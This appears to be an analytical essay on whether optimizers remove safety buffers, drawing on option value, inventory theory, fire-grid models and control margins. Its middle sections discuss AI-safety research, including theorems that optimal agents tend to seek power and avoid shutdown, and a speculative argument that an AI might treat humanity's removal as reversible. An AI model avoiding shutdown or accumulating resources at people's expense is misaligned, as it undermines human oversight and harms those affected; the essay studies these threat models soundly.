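Ordinary Bayesian updating can't raise the probability of an event from zero, and it can't assign a probability to an event that isn't in the model. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) offers a theory of how beliefs should change when someone discovers a new possibility. The probabilities of the old possibilities shrink by the same proportion, so their relative odds stay the same.

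Suppose a manager expects a normal year with probability 80 percent, a strike with 15 percent and a flood with 5 percent. The manager then learns that a court can freeze shipments and gives such an order a 10 percent chance. The other probabilities fall to 72, 13.5 and 4.5 percent, and a strike is still three times as likely as a flood. This revision is called reverse Bayesianism because ordinary Bayesian updating would undo it, restoring the original figures if the manager later ruled out court orders.

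Karni and Vierø distinguish two kinds of discovery. Discovering a new action or consequence enlarges the decision maker's world, while discovering a new link between known actions and consequences shows that an event once thought impossible can happen. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that also rule out something once thought possible.

Keeping the odds fixed isn't always sensible. If the court case reveals that the supplier is nearly bankrupt, a strike over unpaid wages becomes more likely relative to a flood. The theory also does little to help people prepare for unforeseen events, because it applies only after they discover a new possibility. Even then it doesn't determine how likely the new event is, so the manager had to supply the 10 percent figure.

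Later models let a decision maker assign a probability to encountering something new and a value to its unknown consequence, which can change a plan. If ten-day fires happen every five years on average, the last unit of a 100-unit reserve saves $40 a year and costs $52 to hold, so a planner would drop it. A further 10 percent annual chance that something unknown stops deliveries for ten days adds $20 to that saving, and the unit becomes worth keeping. But the planner needs some basis for the 10 percent. In *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (1998), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini were already discussing the hurdles to using such models in contract theory.

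### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues quantify premise 1. In their model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome a reward between −1 and 1, and an AI system that knows its environment maximizes a proxy that the designer fixed beforehand. Their theorem gives the minimum number of bits about the true preferences that the proxy must contain to keep average results above a safety threshold, V†, below which results count as catastrophic.

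The threshold lies between two benchmarks. The higher one is the best result available from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For an electricity grid, this means roughly that the present human managers keep running it while the AI does nothing useful. The lower one comes from an AI that skillfully maximizes a reward function containing no information about what the designer wants. Its results have mean V̄ and standard deviation σ̄, both of which Marklund and colleagues expect to be close to zero. The bound is

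bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. It grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The other factor depends on p, the average chance across possible environments that a capable agent could bring about the single most attainable outcome. A safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy must in effect contain a list of about 1/p alternatives.

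Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains grid software, where an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would be prohibitive.

The estimate of terabytes may be too high, because the bound counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. For example, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits, and with p at one in a million the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. The bound would reach terabytes for a single outcome only if safe outcomes were so rare that isolating one meant halving the set of possibilities trillions of times. That could be true of raw data, since almost no random sequence of sensor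 readings describes a working grid.

The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would give no information about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula stays the same except that p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that grouping helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

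That last step matters a great deal. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the group's chance is also one in a million. If their chances are independent, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one is attainable, and 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. An agent can reach a broad outcome such as "the hospital has power" by many unrelated routes, which makes the smaller figure more plausible. But the outcomes in such a broad group will rarely all have the same value, since the agent might have kept the hospital powered by cutting off everyone else.

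The bound applies only to an objective fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's capabilities. They also suggest letting it keep learning what the designer wants, through feedback and questions. The second approach resembles a contract that the parties expect to renegotiate, and it works only if the agent asks before it causes damage.

### Buffers that need no list

Planners can protect against events that nobody can list in advance. A reserve of 140 units covers a two-week stoppage and spare hours in a schedule absorb delays, whatever the cause, and cash can pay for repairs that nobody expected to need. But each buffer has limits. The reserve is useless if the warehouse burns down or the parts are defective, and cash buys little when every firm in the region wants the same generator.

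General-purpose buffers, however, are especially vulnerable to optimizers because they have more uses than specialized ones. Cash is useful in an unforeseen emergency because it can buy almost anything, but this also makes it easy for an optimizer to spend beforehand on whatever raises its objective.

The objective or a constraint therefore has to protect the buffer explicitly, and the wording matters as much as it did for the reserve stored at the supplier's factory. If a rule requires access to $1 million, a program might satisfy it with a cheap credit line that the bank can withdraw in a crisis.

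### How large the buffer should be

An extra unit of stock costs $52 a year and saves $200 whenever a stoppage lasts long enough to use it. It pays for itself if such stoppages happen more than 0.26 times a year, or about once in four years. The managers can estimate that frequency from records of past stoppages, which include events that nobody had imagined beforehand. Suppose their company has stocked 50 similar parts for ten years and recorded 150 stoppages of at least five days, 60 of which lasted at least ten. The rates are then 0.3 and 0.12 per part per year, so each part should have at least five days of stock but less than ten.

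Ten years of records on 50 parts are much less informative about disasters. If none of the 500 part-years contains a stoppage of more than a month, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.006 a year, the usual 95 percent confidence limit. If such a stoppage would destroy a $10 million business, the average loss could be as high as $60,000 a year. If a single event such as an epidemic would stop all 50 parts at once, the company has only ten years of evidence, and the limit rises to 0.3 a year.

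Some decision rules need no probabilities. Preparing for the worst case gives no answer here, because one can always imagine a longer stoppage. A milder rule minimizes the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what a plan costs and what the best plan would have cost in hindsight. With at most one stoppage a year, each surplus unit wastes $52 and each missing unit loses a net $148, so the rule is to hold 74 percent of the stock that the longest possible stoppage would require. The reserve should then be about 104 units if that stoppage is 14 days, and 444 units, more than twice what the shelf can hold, if it is 60 days.

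The rule replaces an unknown probability with an unknown maximum, which is no easier to find for events nobody has thought of. Neither the records nor the rule determines how much to spend on protection against such events, so someone has to decide, as a household decides how much insurance to buy. An optimizer can then get the most protection for that money.

### Old slack as evidence

Somebody once chose to keep 140 units, and that choice gives the managers one other source of information. Chesterton's fence, named after the writer G. K. Chesterton, is the principle that you should not remove a fence until you know why someone put it there.

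Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned a similar idea into an algorithm. In one of their small simulated rooms, a robot's only instruction is to reach a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. A person, Alice, has been moving around the room. The algorithm estimates which preferences would make the room's present state likely, given what she might have done. An intact vase would be surprising if she didn't mind breaking it, so the robot goes around it.

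A reserve's survival is stronger evidence that it is useful if someone had the chance to remove it. Suppose managers review their stock every year and each time have a 20 percent chance of cutting any reserve that serves no purpose. A useless reserve would survive ten reviews only 11 percent of the time. If useful reserves always survive and the managers began with even odds, they should be about 90 percent confident that a reserve still there after ten reviews is useful. If nobody ever reviewed the stock, a reserve's survival is no evidence that it is useful.

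Shah and colleagues found the same pattern. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the algorithm inferred almost nothing about it, and the robot broke it. The robot avoided the vase when the algorithm was uncertain where Alice had started, because the algorithm then included routes that passed the vase. A longer assumed past also strengthened the inference that she wanted the vase intact.

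Buffers raise a difficulty that vases don't, because people are supposed to use them. In another test, Alice had put one of two spare batteries into a toy train. The algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run, but also that she didn't want batteries, since the two preferences were almost impossible to tell apart. The robot still correctly delivered the remaining battery. In a warehouse, though, the same mistake could lead a system to treat a reserve as unwanted because a recent emergency had depleted it.

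These experiments used tiny worlds and gave the algorithm a complete model of how each one worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots, using learned models instead, and reproduced a particular skill from a single observed state. A company's stockroom is much harder to interpret. Some margins also exist without anyone having chosen to create them. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need it, but the method would not identify it as something they want, because human actions didn't put it there.

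Good evidence that a reserve once had a purpose doesn't show that it is still worth $7,280 a year, because the supplier may have moved to a safer building. Inferred preferences usually favor leaving things as they are, while the stated objective usually calls for change. Shah and colleagues added the two together with an adjustable weight, but they suggest that a robot might do better to point out the conflict and ask. A planning program could likewise flag the reserve before cutting it, though this helps only if someone at the warehouse remembers why it was there.

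## Whether a better-informed optimizer would keep buffers

The best case against the thesis is that slack is valuable, so an optimizer that predicts the future well enough will keep it. Suppose a company owns a spare generator that costs $10,000 a year, including the interest the company could earn on the sale price. The spare prevents a $500,000 loss if the main generator fails, so it pays for itself if the chance of failure is above 2 percent a year. A planning program that estimates the chance at 0.5 percent calculates that the spare will save an average of only $2,500 a year, and sells it. If the true chance is 3 percent, the spare would have saved an average of $15,000 a year, so selling it leaves the company $5,000 a year worse off on average. With the correct estimate, the same program would have kept the generator.

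In this case more optimization power, here a better model of the world, preserves a margin, but only because the objective counts the $500,000. A program told to minimize running costs would sell the generator even if it knew the date of the next failure. Better information can also remove a margin. A program that learned the true chance of failure was 0.5 percent would rightly sell a spare that nervous managers had kept for years.

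### What it is worth to wait

Often nobody knows the right figure yet. Suppose the program considers 0.5 percent and 3 percent equally likely. At the average, 1.75 percent, the spare saves $8,750 a year and costs $10,000, so a program that works with averages sells it. But an engineering survey next year will show which figure is right, and if the company sells the spare now, it could not replace it at a sensible price. If the figure is 3 percent, the spare will save $5,000 a year more than it costs for its remaining ten years, or $50,000 in total. If the figure is 0.5 percent, the company can sell the spare then. Keeping it until the survey therefore costs $1,250 on average and gives the company an even chance of gaining $50,000, which is worth $25,000 on average.

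That $25,000 is the spare's option value, meaning what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. In general it equals

E[max(keep, sell)] − max(E[keep], E[sell])

where E stands for an average over what the survey might find. The first term is the average result of choosing after the survey, $25,000. The second is the best result of committing to a choice beforehand, which here is zero, from selling.

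*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea of option value for decisions about land, as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets it out in its simplest form. A planner can permanently develop a tract of land now or leave it alone for one period, and then learns what development and preservation are each worth. A planner who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages undervalues waiting, a mistake Fisher says he and generations of cost-benefit analysts have made. The extra value of waiting, called option value, is never negative, because the planner can always ignore the new information. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so it applies even when planning programs minimize average cost, as they usually do.

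The case for keeping the generator depends on the sale being hard to reverse, the company being able to delay it, and the company learning something in the meantime. If the company could buy the generator back next year at the price it sold for, it would sell now, save $1,250, and buy it back if the survey found a 3 percent risk. If no survey were coming, waiting would cost $1,250 a year and gain nothing. Bernanke (1980) argues similarly in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that investors should commit only when waiting would cost more than the information gained is worth.

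The information must also arrive whether or not the planner acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. The assumption can fail for buffers. A warehouse manager may find out how long customers will tolerate a delay only by running short, and the value of learning is then a reason to cut the buffer.

A short horizon can cancel option value too. A manager whose objective covers only this year's costs would sell the generator, because the $1,250 falls within the year and the gains come later. Ordinary discounting has much less effect. The company would have to discount the future at about 200 percent a year for selling to be the better choice. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) shows that, under certain conditions, counting an asset's option value has the same effect as lowering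 the discount rate on its future benefits. The horizon and the discount rate are both part of the objective, so a generator sold because of either one is evidence for the rival view.

### Buffers that option value protects, and buffers it delays

A warehouse that sells 100 spare parts can usually buy them back within weeks, so cutting stock is reversible until a stoppage begins. Option value therefore adds little to the ordinary case for holding spare parts. It adds much more to the case for keeping margins that take years to rebuild, such as a trained reserve crew or a second supplier that would close without the contract.

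The amount of stock can also vary, while Arrow and Fisher's planner either develops the land or doesn't. Hanemann's later article, *Information and the concept of option value*, finds that some of the conclusions need modifying when the planner can choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for holding back is nonetheless more general than economists had recognized. That case fails, however, for people who are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another.

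The same reasoning can count against a buffer that the company doesn't own yet. In their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck considered a firm deciding whether to build a factory now, at a cost it can't recover, or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The firm may do better to wait even if the factory looks profitable on average. Fisher proved that the value of waiting here is formally the same as in the land problem.

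Suppose the company has no spare generator, and a new one costs $80,000, lasts ten years, costs nothing to run and has no resale value. It would avert losses of $150,000 over its life if the chance of failure is 3 percent, and $25,000 if it is 0.5 percent. The two are equally likely, so the average is $87,500 and buying now gains $7,500 on average. If the company waits for the survey, it will buy only if the chance is 3 percent. That gives it an even chance of a $70,000 gain, worth $35,000 (ignoring interest). The survey that was a reason to keep the old generator is therefore a reason to delay buying a new one, so a well-informed program waits and the company goes a year without a spare.

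Firms do seem to reason like this. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that most investment spending is largely irreversible and that firms can delay it. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that Canadian copper mines' decisions about how much capacity to build, and when, fitted option theory and did not fit the simpler rule of investing whenever expected returns exceed costs. This is evidence that real planners value flexibility, but a mine that waits for better price information also goes without spare capacity in the meantime.

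### Better forecasts and smaller stocks

Information also replaces buffers. The standard model of how much to stock takes its name from a newsvendor who buys papers in the morning and can't return the leftovers. One more paper gains Cu, the cost of being a unit short, if demand turns out high enough, and otherwise loses Co, the cost of having a unit left over. The vendor should keep adding papers until the chance that demand is no greater than the stock, Q, reaches

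P(demand ≤ Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

If a missing unit costs 19 times as much as a leftover one, a vendor should stock enough to meet demand 95 percent of the time.

The cost of a shortage is the hardest number to obtain. *The Role of Inventory in Delivery-Time Competition* derives it from how customers and competing firms behave, and uses similar formulas to decide whether a firm should hold finished goods at all or make each item to order. Debo and van Ryzin (2009) consider a firm that might want to run out, because a sell-out makes a product look popular and attracts more buyers. Better information about its customers could justify such a firm holding less stock.

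For a warehouse that has to wait for deliveries, the corresponding formula is

safety stock = z × σ × √L

where σ is the typical error in a day's demand forecast, L is the number of days a delivery takes, and z depends on the service level, the chance of getting through the wait without running out. For 95 percent, z is 1.645. The square root appears because, if the daily errors are independent, high days and low days partly cancel.

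With a daily error of 100 units and a nine-day wait, the buffer is 1.645 × 100 × 3, or about 494 units. A better forecasting program that reduces the error to 60 cuts the buffer to about 296 units while maintaining the same 95 percent service. At the original error, shortening the wait from nine days to four would reduce the buffer to 329 units.

Suppose deliveries stop for a reason the model doesn't include. If the warehouse ships 200 units a day, the old buffer lasts about two and a half days and the new one about a day and a half. The extra day was a by-product of poor forecasts, not a deliberate protection against stoppages, and it disappeared when the forecasts improved. The cut may still be right, because at the earlier prices extra stock pays for itself only if long stoppages come more often than about once in four years. But the safety-stock formula doesn't take stoppages into account.

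Information about a rare danger, as in the generator example, can justify a larger buffer, while information about everyday variation, as in the forecast example, usually shrinks one. A planning program gets far more information about everyday variation. It observes demand 365 times a year, whereas a factory fire that happens once in ten years on average has a better than one-in-three chance of never appearing in ten years of records. Its knowledge of everyday variation may therefore improve first, and buffers may shrink for years before the program learns anything that would restore them.

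This is a weakness in the model that a broader model can correct. The revised program that included a cost for lost orders and allowed for a ten-day closure every three years would hold 100 units however well it forecast demand. The by-product is the sole protection only when nobody has thought of the danger.

A firm that doesn't know what its customers will order can either hold stock or find out what they want. Milgrom and Roberts (1988) gave this idea its name in *Communication and Inventory as Substitutes in Organizing Production*. Dudley and Lasserre (1986), in *Information As Substitute for Inventories*, used it to explain why North American manufacturers had been holding less stock relative to sales. Some theories predicted that unfilled orders or price swings would rise as stocks fell, but neither had. Dudley and Lasserre proposed that cheaper communication had let firms replace stock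 with information, and data on Canadian inventories and on telecommunications between Canada and Europe did not contradict this. The support is modest because the same data might not contradict rival theories either. Lin and Mithas (2008), in *Information Technology and Inventories*, found that computing replaced stocks of raw materials but was associated with larger stocks of finished goods.

### The theorem on keeping options open

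A more general argument needs no assumptions about generators or demand. If having more options helps with almost any goal, a capable optimizer should tend to keep them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) proves a version of this for agents that move among a finite number of states and collect a reward in each.

Suppose an agent must turn left or right. Turning left leads permanently to state A, and turning right lets it settle in either B or C. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Turning left is best only when A gets the 3, which happens in two of the six, and turning right is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues generalize this count. In the situations their theorem covers, for any set of rewards, at least as many assignments of those rewards to the states favor the choice with more options as favor the choice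 with fewer.

The result has two main conditions. There must be a way to swap the labels of some states so that everything the agent could do by turning left has a counterpart on the right, and the agent must have no other way to reach the states on either side. The result then holds however much the agent discounts the future, but few environments are so symmetrical. A second theorem applies more widely. It covers agents that optimize only their average reward over an unlimited time, and it compares only the places where an agent could end up. It implies that such agents tend to avoid being shut down, since shutdown is a single state with no exit. An agent that optimizes only its next reward has no such tendency.

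Both theorems concern optimal agents that can see the whole state of their world. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), later work extended the results to some suboptimal agents and to agents that learn their own goals.

In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a robot crossing a room tends not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer possible futures. This tendency is measured across every way of reassigning the rewards, most of which make the state of the vase matter. An objective that omits the vase gives the robot no reason to spare it. The inevitability argument concerns margins that the objective omits, so the example does not directly support the idea that an optimizer would keep them as buffers.

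Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent maximizes its own rewards, so what would be best under a reshuffled version of them is not much of a guide to its behavior. Designers also don't choose objectives at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Thorstad then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only does harmless things such as counting sheep. With enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering Dreamland for good. A sensible agent would presumably see little difference between those states, so the number of states is a poor measure of how many options it has.

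In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision trees to defend a more modest version. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to take a choice that leaves open every prospect another does, plus some more. If the choice expands the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to take it and will accept some risk to do so. Free information fits the pattern, because an agent can always ignore it. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that such information never makes an ideal decision maker worse off on average. But "worse off" here is measured by the agent's objective, and the better forecasts above raised the objective by cutting the buffer.

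Tarsney's main reservation is that most real choices close some options and open others, so one can't rank them without knowing the agent's goals. Whether to keep the warehouse's reserve is such a choice. Keeping 140 units lets the company fill orders during a stoppage, while selling 130 of them gives it cash to use for something else. An optimizer that wanted to keep its options open might well sell the parts and save the money.

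### Would an advanced AI be cautious?

The online essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks. It disputes Russell's remark that optimizers push unconstrained variables to extreme values. It argues that an AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible would still be ignorant of much of the universe, so undiscovered physics might ruin its plan, or a distant rival might notice it and attack. The AI would do better to gather knowledge first, avoid irreversible steps, and make paperclips only from resources it was sure it could spare.

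This is the Arrow and Fisher argument with an AI as the planner, and it depends on the same conditions. A critic replied to the essay that gathering information might itself require extreme measures. Another commenter gave the example of an AI using a good part of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope. A third warned that a reckless AI would overwhelm the cautious ones, which would give a cautious AI a reason not to delay.

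The essay replies that Russell's remark suits textbook problems, where a solver can set a variable to any value and then change it back. In the real world some states have no way out, so an optimizer that tries an extreme value to learn about it can get stuck there. This is a fair correction, though the essay offers no proof and calls parts of its argument handwavy. The argument gives an AI a reason to hesitate before destroying something it might later need.

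The protection may not extend to people. The essay concedes that an AI could store human DNA and regard humanity's removal as reversible. In the generator example, this would correspond to selling the spare with an agreement to buy it back.

### Whose options the optimizer keeps

Keeping an option open has value only to someone whose objective includes what the option might yield. The planner in Fisher's model subtracts environmental costs from the benefits of development, so the option to preserve the land has value to the planner. A private developer with the same information but no stake in the wildlife might also wait, to find out whether houses or offices will sell better, but will build at once if both prospects are good.

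Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say they don't yet have a formal account of when this happens. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's reply that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with. Thorstad adds that an agent can value options without valuing them above everything else. Both replies are reasonable, but an optimizer can use up other people's slack without disempowering them, as Armstrong's widget maker would by securing its own supplies.

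Businesses routinely leave their suppliers to hold stock for them. Abernathy, Dunlop and colleagues (1995) describe how American clothing retailers that kept little stock pressed manufacturers to fill orders quickly, so the manufacturers had to either hold more finished clothes or change how they made them. In drop-shipping, a retailer forwards each order to a wholesaler, who sends the goods from its own stock. *Incentives through inventory control in supply chains* reports that this was the main way of filling orders for 30 percent of internet retailers by 2002, compared with 5 percent of retailers that also sold through other channels. The retailer can change its range at any time because it never owns the unsold goods.

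Moving a buffer can also shrink it. Suppose five retailers each face the nine-day wait and the daily error of 100 units, and each holds 494 units, about 2,470 in all. If one wholesaler holds the stock instead and the retailers' errors are independent, the same formula calls for 1,103 units, because a busy week for one retailer tends to offset a slow week for another. Service stays at 95 percent with less than half the stock. But the five retailers together sell 1,000 units a day, so if the wholesaler's deliveries stop, they all run out after about a day, whereas their own stocks would have lasted about two and a half. Until deliveries stop, each retailer's planning program would show lower costs and an unchanged service level.

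## Designs robust to expected shocks and fragile to others

A wholesaler's pooled stock handles ordinary swings in demand well but a halt in deliveries badly. Engineers have worked out two examples of this pattern in detail: a model forest laid out to lose as little timber as possible to fire, and the automatic control of an unstable machine. The control theorist John Doyle worked on both.

### A forest planted for yield

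Carlson and Doyle (1998), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, modeled a forest as a 32-by-32 grid of cells, each empty or holding a tree. One spark lands on the grid. It is more likely to land in some places than others, and the forester knows the probabilities. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighboring cells, stopping at empty cells. The objective is yield, the average share of the grid that still has trees afterward.

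In a model forest laid out on a grid, empty cells produce no timber, but a line of them can stop a fire. When trees are planted at random on a very large grid, the yield is highest with trees in about 59 percent of the cells. Above that density, most of the trees soon belong to one connected cluster that a single spark can destroy. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, each in the cell where it raised the expected yield most. This produced dense blocks of trees separated by thin firebreaks, with yields above 0.9.

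The firebreaks are close together where sparks are common and far apart where sparks are rare, so most fires are small and a few are very large. Fire sizes follow a power law even when spark probabilities fall off quickly with distance. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves one version of the model exactly. In that version, fires of at least four times a given size are only eight times rarer than fires of at least that size.

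The layout is also sensitive to things the forester didn't plan for. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets a fire spread to the next block. If sparks land evenly across a forest designed for clustered sparks, large fires become more common than small ones. Small changes to a random forest hardly affect its fires, but at the same density those fires are already much larger than the designed forest's.

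*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), a follow-up with the same short title, found that even small amounts of design produce these features, so they don't require an especially powerful optimizer. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) comes close to the strong thesis, claiming that specialized structure and "robust yet fragile" behavior are "inevitably intertwined" rather than accidents of design. But in the original article, Carlson and Doyle noted that a designer can give up some yield to protect the forest against flaws or multiple sparks. They also stressed that the model did not realistically represent any forest.

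### Why the safest land has the largest fires

Larger patches need less firebreak per hectare but lose more trees when a spark lands. If p is the chance of a spark per hectare and s is the area of a patch, the average loss per hectare is

p × s + c/√s

where c reflects the cost of firebreaks. The first term is timber lost to fire. The second is land given up to firebreaks, and it shrinks with patch size because a large patch has less edge for its area. Newman and colleagues showed that the best patch size is proportional to p^(−2/3). Land one-eighth as likely to be struck therefore gets patches four times as large, with half as much firebreak per hectare.

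Suppose sparks are eight times as likely to land in one half of a forest as in the other, and the best layout has patches of 1 hectare in the risky half and 4 hectares in the safe half. (These figures are invented.) A spark then burns 1.33 hectares on average. If a new campsite swaps the risks of the two halves, the average rises to 3.67 hectares. A forester who knew nothing about where sparks land would use equal patches. With the same length of firebreak, each patch would be 1.78 hectares, and a spark would burn that much wherever it landed.

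Here better information reduces losses by a quarter as long as it stays true, and doubles them if the pattern reverses.

### A forester who dislikes large fires

Yield counts each lost tree equally, whether the fire burns one tree or the whole forest. Newman and colleagues pointed out that the power law depends on this choice. They kept the same forest and sparks but gave the optimizer a risk-averse objective, in which the value of losing a fraction s of the forest is

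(1 − s)^α / α

When α is 1, this is equivalent to maximizing yield. When α is −3 and half the forest has burned, the next tree lost counts 16 times as much as the first. When α is −5, it counts 64 times as much.

On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, mean yield was 0.904 under the original objective, 0.900 with α at −3 and 0.888 with α at −5. The changed objectives made very large fires much rarer and eliminated the risk of losing the whole forest. This is good evidence for the rival view, because only the objective changed, and the largest losses shrank while mean yield fell by less than 2 percent.

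Protection may require a larger sacrifice in other systems, as Newman and colleagues acknowledge. Manning, Carlson and Doyle point out in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that trees in the grid model fill an area, while firebreaks are lines only one cell wide, so firebreaks take up a vanishing share of the land as the grid gets finer. This helps explain why protection requires so little sacrifice in the model. The expense of a spare generator doesn't become negligible in this way.

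The risk-averse objective also covers only fires from the expected sparks. Newman and colleagues conjectured that it would help with gaps in firebreaks and shifted sparks, because the largest patches are smaller, but they didn't test this. The two-part forest gives the conjecture some support. If the objective penalizes the square of the area burned, a simple form of risk aversion, the best patches become about 1.2 and 2.8 hectares with the same length of firebreak.

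| Objective or rule | Average area burned, sparks as expected | Average area burned, danger reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest average area burned | 1.33 hectares | 3.67 hectares |
| Smallest average squared area | 1.40 hectares | 2.64 hectares |
| Equal patches | 1.78 hectares | 1.78 hectares |

The risk-averse layout burns 5 percent more in the expected case and 28 percent less in the reversed one. It protects against a reversal even though the objective doesn't include one, which is the kind of result that would support the rival view.

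But risk aversion gives this protection only if the forester gave the safe half some chance of a spark, so it helps with dangers a planner underestimates but not with those the model leaves out.

### Judging a layout by its latest fire

In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) later simulated evolution in a population of up to 1,000 small forests that copied themselves with random changes. To vary how much of the danger affected selection, they scored some forests, called tortoises, on their average yield over all possible sparks, and the others, called hares, on their yield after a single spark in each generation.

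The tortoise forests had a firebreak near the corner where sparks were rarest. The hare forests lost theirs and grew trees there instead, which gave them higher yields in most generations, so they crowded out the tortoises. When a spark did land in that corner, the hares' yields fell below 0.4, the level at which a forest died, and nearly all of them died at once. The tortoises then multiplied until the hares recovered and overtook them again. The cycle could repeat only because the researchers always kept 50 forests of each type alive. Without that protection, one type took over early, largely by luck, and if it was the hares, they eventually died out.

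Both types faced the same sparks and could make the same changes, so the difference came from how the researchers scored them. A hare's score contains too little information to show what the buffer is for, like the accounts of a warehouse that hasn't yet had a fire. The experiment supports the idea that an optimizer with more information about rare dangers keeps more of its buffers. It also shows why such an optimizer may lose to a short-sighted competitor before those dangers occur.

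In another version, forests bred under evenly spread sparks developed a roughly uniform grid of firebreaks, much like the equal patches in the table. Where sparks were clustered, they did worse than specialized forests, but they almost never suffered a mass extinction, and they took over when a rare spark wiped out the specialists. Neither version tested the conjecture about risk aversion directly, since none of the forests had a risk-averse objective.

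### A forest with many owners

A single designer rarely controls a whole power grid or supply chain. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided a 128-by-128 grid of cells into equal plots, varying the number of owners from one to 16,384. Each owner tried to maximize the number of surviving trees on its own plot, minus the cost of planting, and ignored the damage its trees might do to others. The researchers had the owners repeatedly revise their plots in turn to approximate an equilibrium in which no owner could gain by changing its plot alone.

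A single owner concentrated firebreaks in the corner where lightning was most likely. When there were several owners, those far from that corner built firebreaks too, because they couldn't rely on their neighbors to stop a fire. Some neighbors ended up sharing firebreaks that protected them both. These extra firebreaks were wasteful by the single owner's standard, and tree density fell as the number of owners rose to 1,024. But the owners' combined result stayed close to the best possible with up to about 256 owners.

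Vorobeychik and colleagues then moved the center of the lightning to random places without letting anyone replant. Forests with 16 to 1,024 owners lost less of their value than the forest with one owner, because the firebreaks that had seemed wasteful protected them from a change nobody had planned for.

When planting was free, dividing the forest into still smaller plots destroyed this advantage. With 4,096 owners, each plot was only two cells by two, so a firebreak took up too much land to be worthwhile unless lightning was very likely. The owners' combined result fell nearly to zero. With one owner per cell, leaving a cell empty earned its owner nothing, so everyone planted and a single strike burned the whole forest. The decline was smaller when planting had a cost.

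Even under the expected pattern of lightning strikes, the largest fires were bigger in forests with more owners. A moderately divided forest therefore coped better than a single owner's when that pattern changed, but not with the largest fires when it stayed the same.

This experiment partly supports the view that optimization power causes fragility, because the layout a single optimizer coordinated across the whole grid was more fragile to changes in where lightning struck. But dividing the forest changes the objectives as well as the power to coordinate, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also qualifies the earlier point that firms trim their buffers because others share the risk. Owners in the model add firebreaks when a neighbor's fire would harm them and they have enough land to protect themselves.

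### A controller with margins that nobody asked for

The second example is controllers, which measure how far a machine has strayed from its target and push it back. Gain margin is how much stronger or weaker that push can be than the designer assumed before the machine becomes unstable. A worn motor, for instance, might deliver only 70 percent of the intended force.

Suppose a machine's deviation grows each second at a rate equal to its current size, as a tilting broom falls faster the further it tilts. The controller pushes back with k times the deviation. If k is below 1, the deviation keeps growing. If k is above 1, it shrinks toward zero. The designer's only objective is to stabilize the machine with as little effort as possible, measured by adding up the square of the push over time. Starting from a deviation of 1, the total is

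k² / (2(k − 1))

The total effort is smallest when k is 2. A k of 1.1 would also stabilize the machine, but the total effort would be about three times as large, because the deviation would last longer and the controller would have to keep pushing. The controller that uses the least effort therefore pushes twice as hard as stability requires, and the machine stays stable as long as the motor keeps more than half its strength. If the objective also penalizes the deviation, the best k is higher and the margin is wider.

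The linear-quadratic regulator extends this calculation to machines with many linked parts. It assumes that the machine responds linearly, and it minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared pushes. Under standard conditions it has guaranteed margins. The machine stays stable if the push weakens by up to half (6 decibels) or strengthens by any amount, or if the response lags by up to 60 degrees of phase, a sixth of a cycle, at the frequency where the lag matters most.

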